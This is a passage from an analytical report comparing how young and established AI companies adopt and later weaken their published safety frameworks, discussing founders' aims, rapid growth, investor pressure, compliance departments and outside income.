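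Revisions give a different comparison. In the pairs of versions that Zhu traced, the young companies weakened, removed or moved 176 of 358 earlier commitments (49 per cent), compared with 54 of 178 (30 per cent) for the older companies. Nearly all of the difference comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than from young companies in general. Each weakened, removed or moved 73 per cent of its earlier commitments, while the figure for xAI, the youngest company, was 25 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI had also made the strongest promises, so they had more to retreat from.

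Twelve cases are too few to separate the effect of a company's age from the effects of its founders' aims, its size or its resources. All six older developers are large companies with other sources of income, and there is no small, old company that depends on selling its own AI models to compare them with. If the older developers behaved alike, this table would not show whether their age or their money was the cause.

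### Conditions that may matter more than age

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and made safety part of the new company's stated purpose. Anthropic published the first framework about two years later. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic's framework describes an executive risk officer in detail, and they gave the company 49 per cent for governance, the highest score in that area. xAI, which is younger still, scored 16 per cent. The contrast suggests that companies adopt a safety practice sooner when their founders care about it. The founders' support may not make the practice last, however, since the same leaders later approved the removal of Anthropic's promise to pause.

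When a company grows very fast, employees who joined after a rule was adopted soon outnumber those who argued for it. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company had grown from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 within a year, and that he was by then among the longest-serving 30 per cent. Most employees had therefore joined after OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023.

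Tolbert and Zucker's account implies that hiring many newcomers should help safety practices become embedded, since newcomers take existing arrangements for granted. But they learn these arrangements by watching colleagues, and a team in which almost everyone is new has few experienced people to watch. In the same year that it grew, OpenAI rewrote its safety framework, weakening, removing or moving 30 of its 41 commitments. Its case suggests that growth leaves rules easy to strengthen or weaken, and gives no sign that newcomers helped keep the old ones in place.

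Investors seem to have pushed young firms in the Stanford project towards formal procedure, though they might also be expected to push for an early launch. Baron and colleagues found that firms whose chief executive favoured the bureaucratic model were more likely to have venture capital, and had usually held it for longer. Investors who want to sell shares to the public need a company that can account for what it does.

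In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, with a binding agreement on secure and responsible development to reassure the American and Emirati governments. Ten months later G42 published a safety framework that scored 38 per cent for governance, second only to Anthropic's. This suggests that firms adopt safety practices faster when an investor asks for them. But G42 had also made the Seoul commitments and had SaferAI's help with the text, so Microsoft's money may have been only part of the reason.

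An established company may already have compliance and security departments whose staff know how to run a review and keep records of it. Microsoft's scores fit this. It came third of the twelve companies for the treatment of risks, which covers security and safeguards, with 28 per cent. For identifying risks it scored 7 per cent, tied for last with Naver and Cohere. Its departments appear to have helped with controls they already understood, but much less with deciding what new dangers to look for. This resembles how Sørensen and Stuart's older firms built on what they knew.

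Such departments also tend to work to the legal requirement. In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. In the February 2026 version, it changed this to every twelve months, explaining in the changelog that it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", as Zhu records. Microsoft's example therefore suggests dependable routines at roughly the level the law requires.

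Meta has loosened its safety framework twice, even though delaying a release should be easier for it than for a company that depends on selling access to its models. Such a company loses income whenever a test postpones a release, whereas Meta earns most of its money from advertising. In March 2025, Meta replaced the published file without changing the version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and the replacement covered only those that would exceed them. A year later, Meta relaxed its rule against releasing "high" risk models.

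Meta partly relaxed its strict gate despite having another source of income, which counts against the idea that such income leads a company to keep one. The example is imperfect, because Meta's models support its other products and its newer rule still requires strong evidence that safeguards withstand attack. But income from elsewhere does not give anyone at a company a reason to defend the gate, and it may even make the gate less important to senior managers, who have larger businesses to run.

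Most young AI developers depend on their models for nearly all of their income. They can change their release process quickly because few people have to agree, but they have more to lose from a late model than established companies, which have more people to persuade. Separating these opposing effects would require records of how long failed tests delayed releases at both kinds of company.
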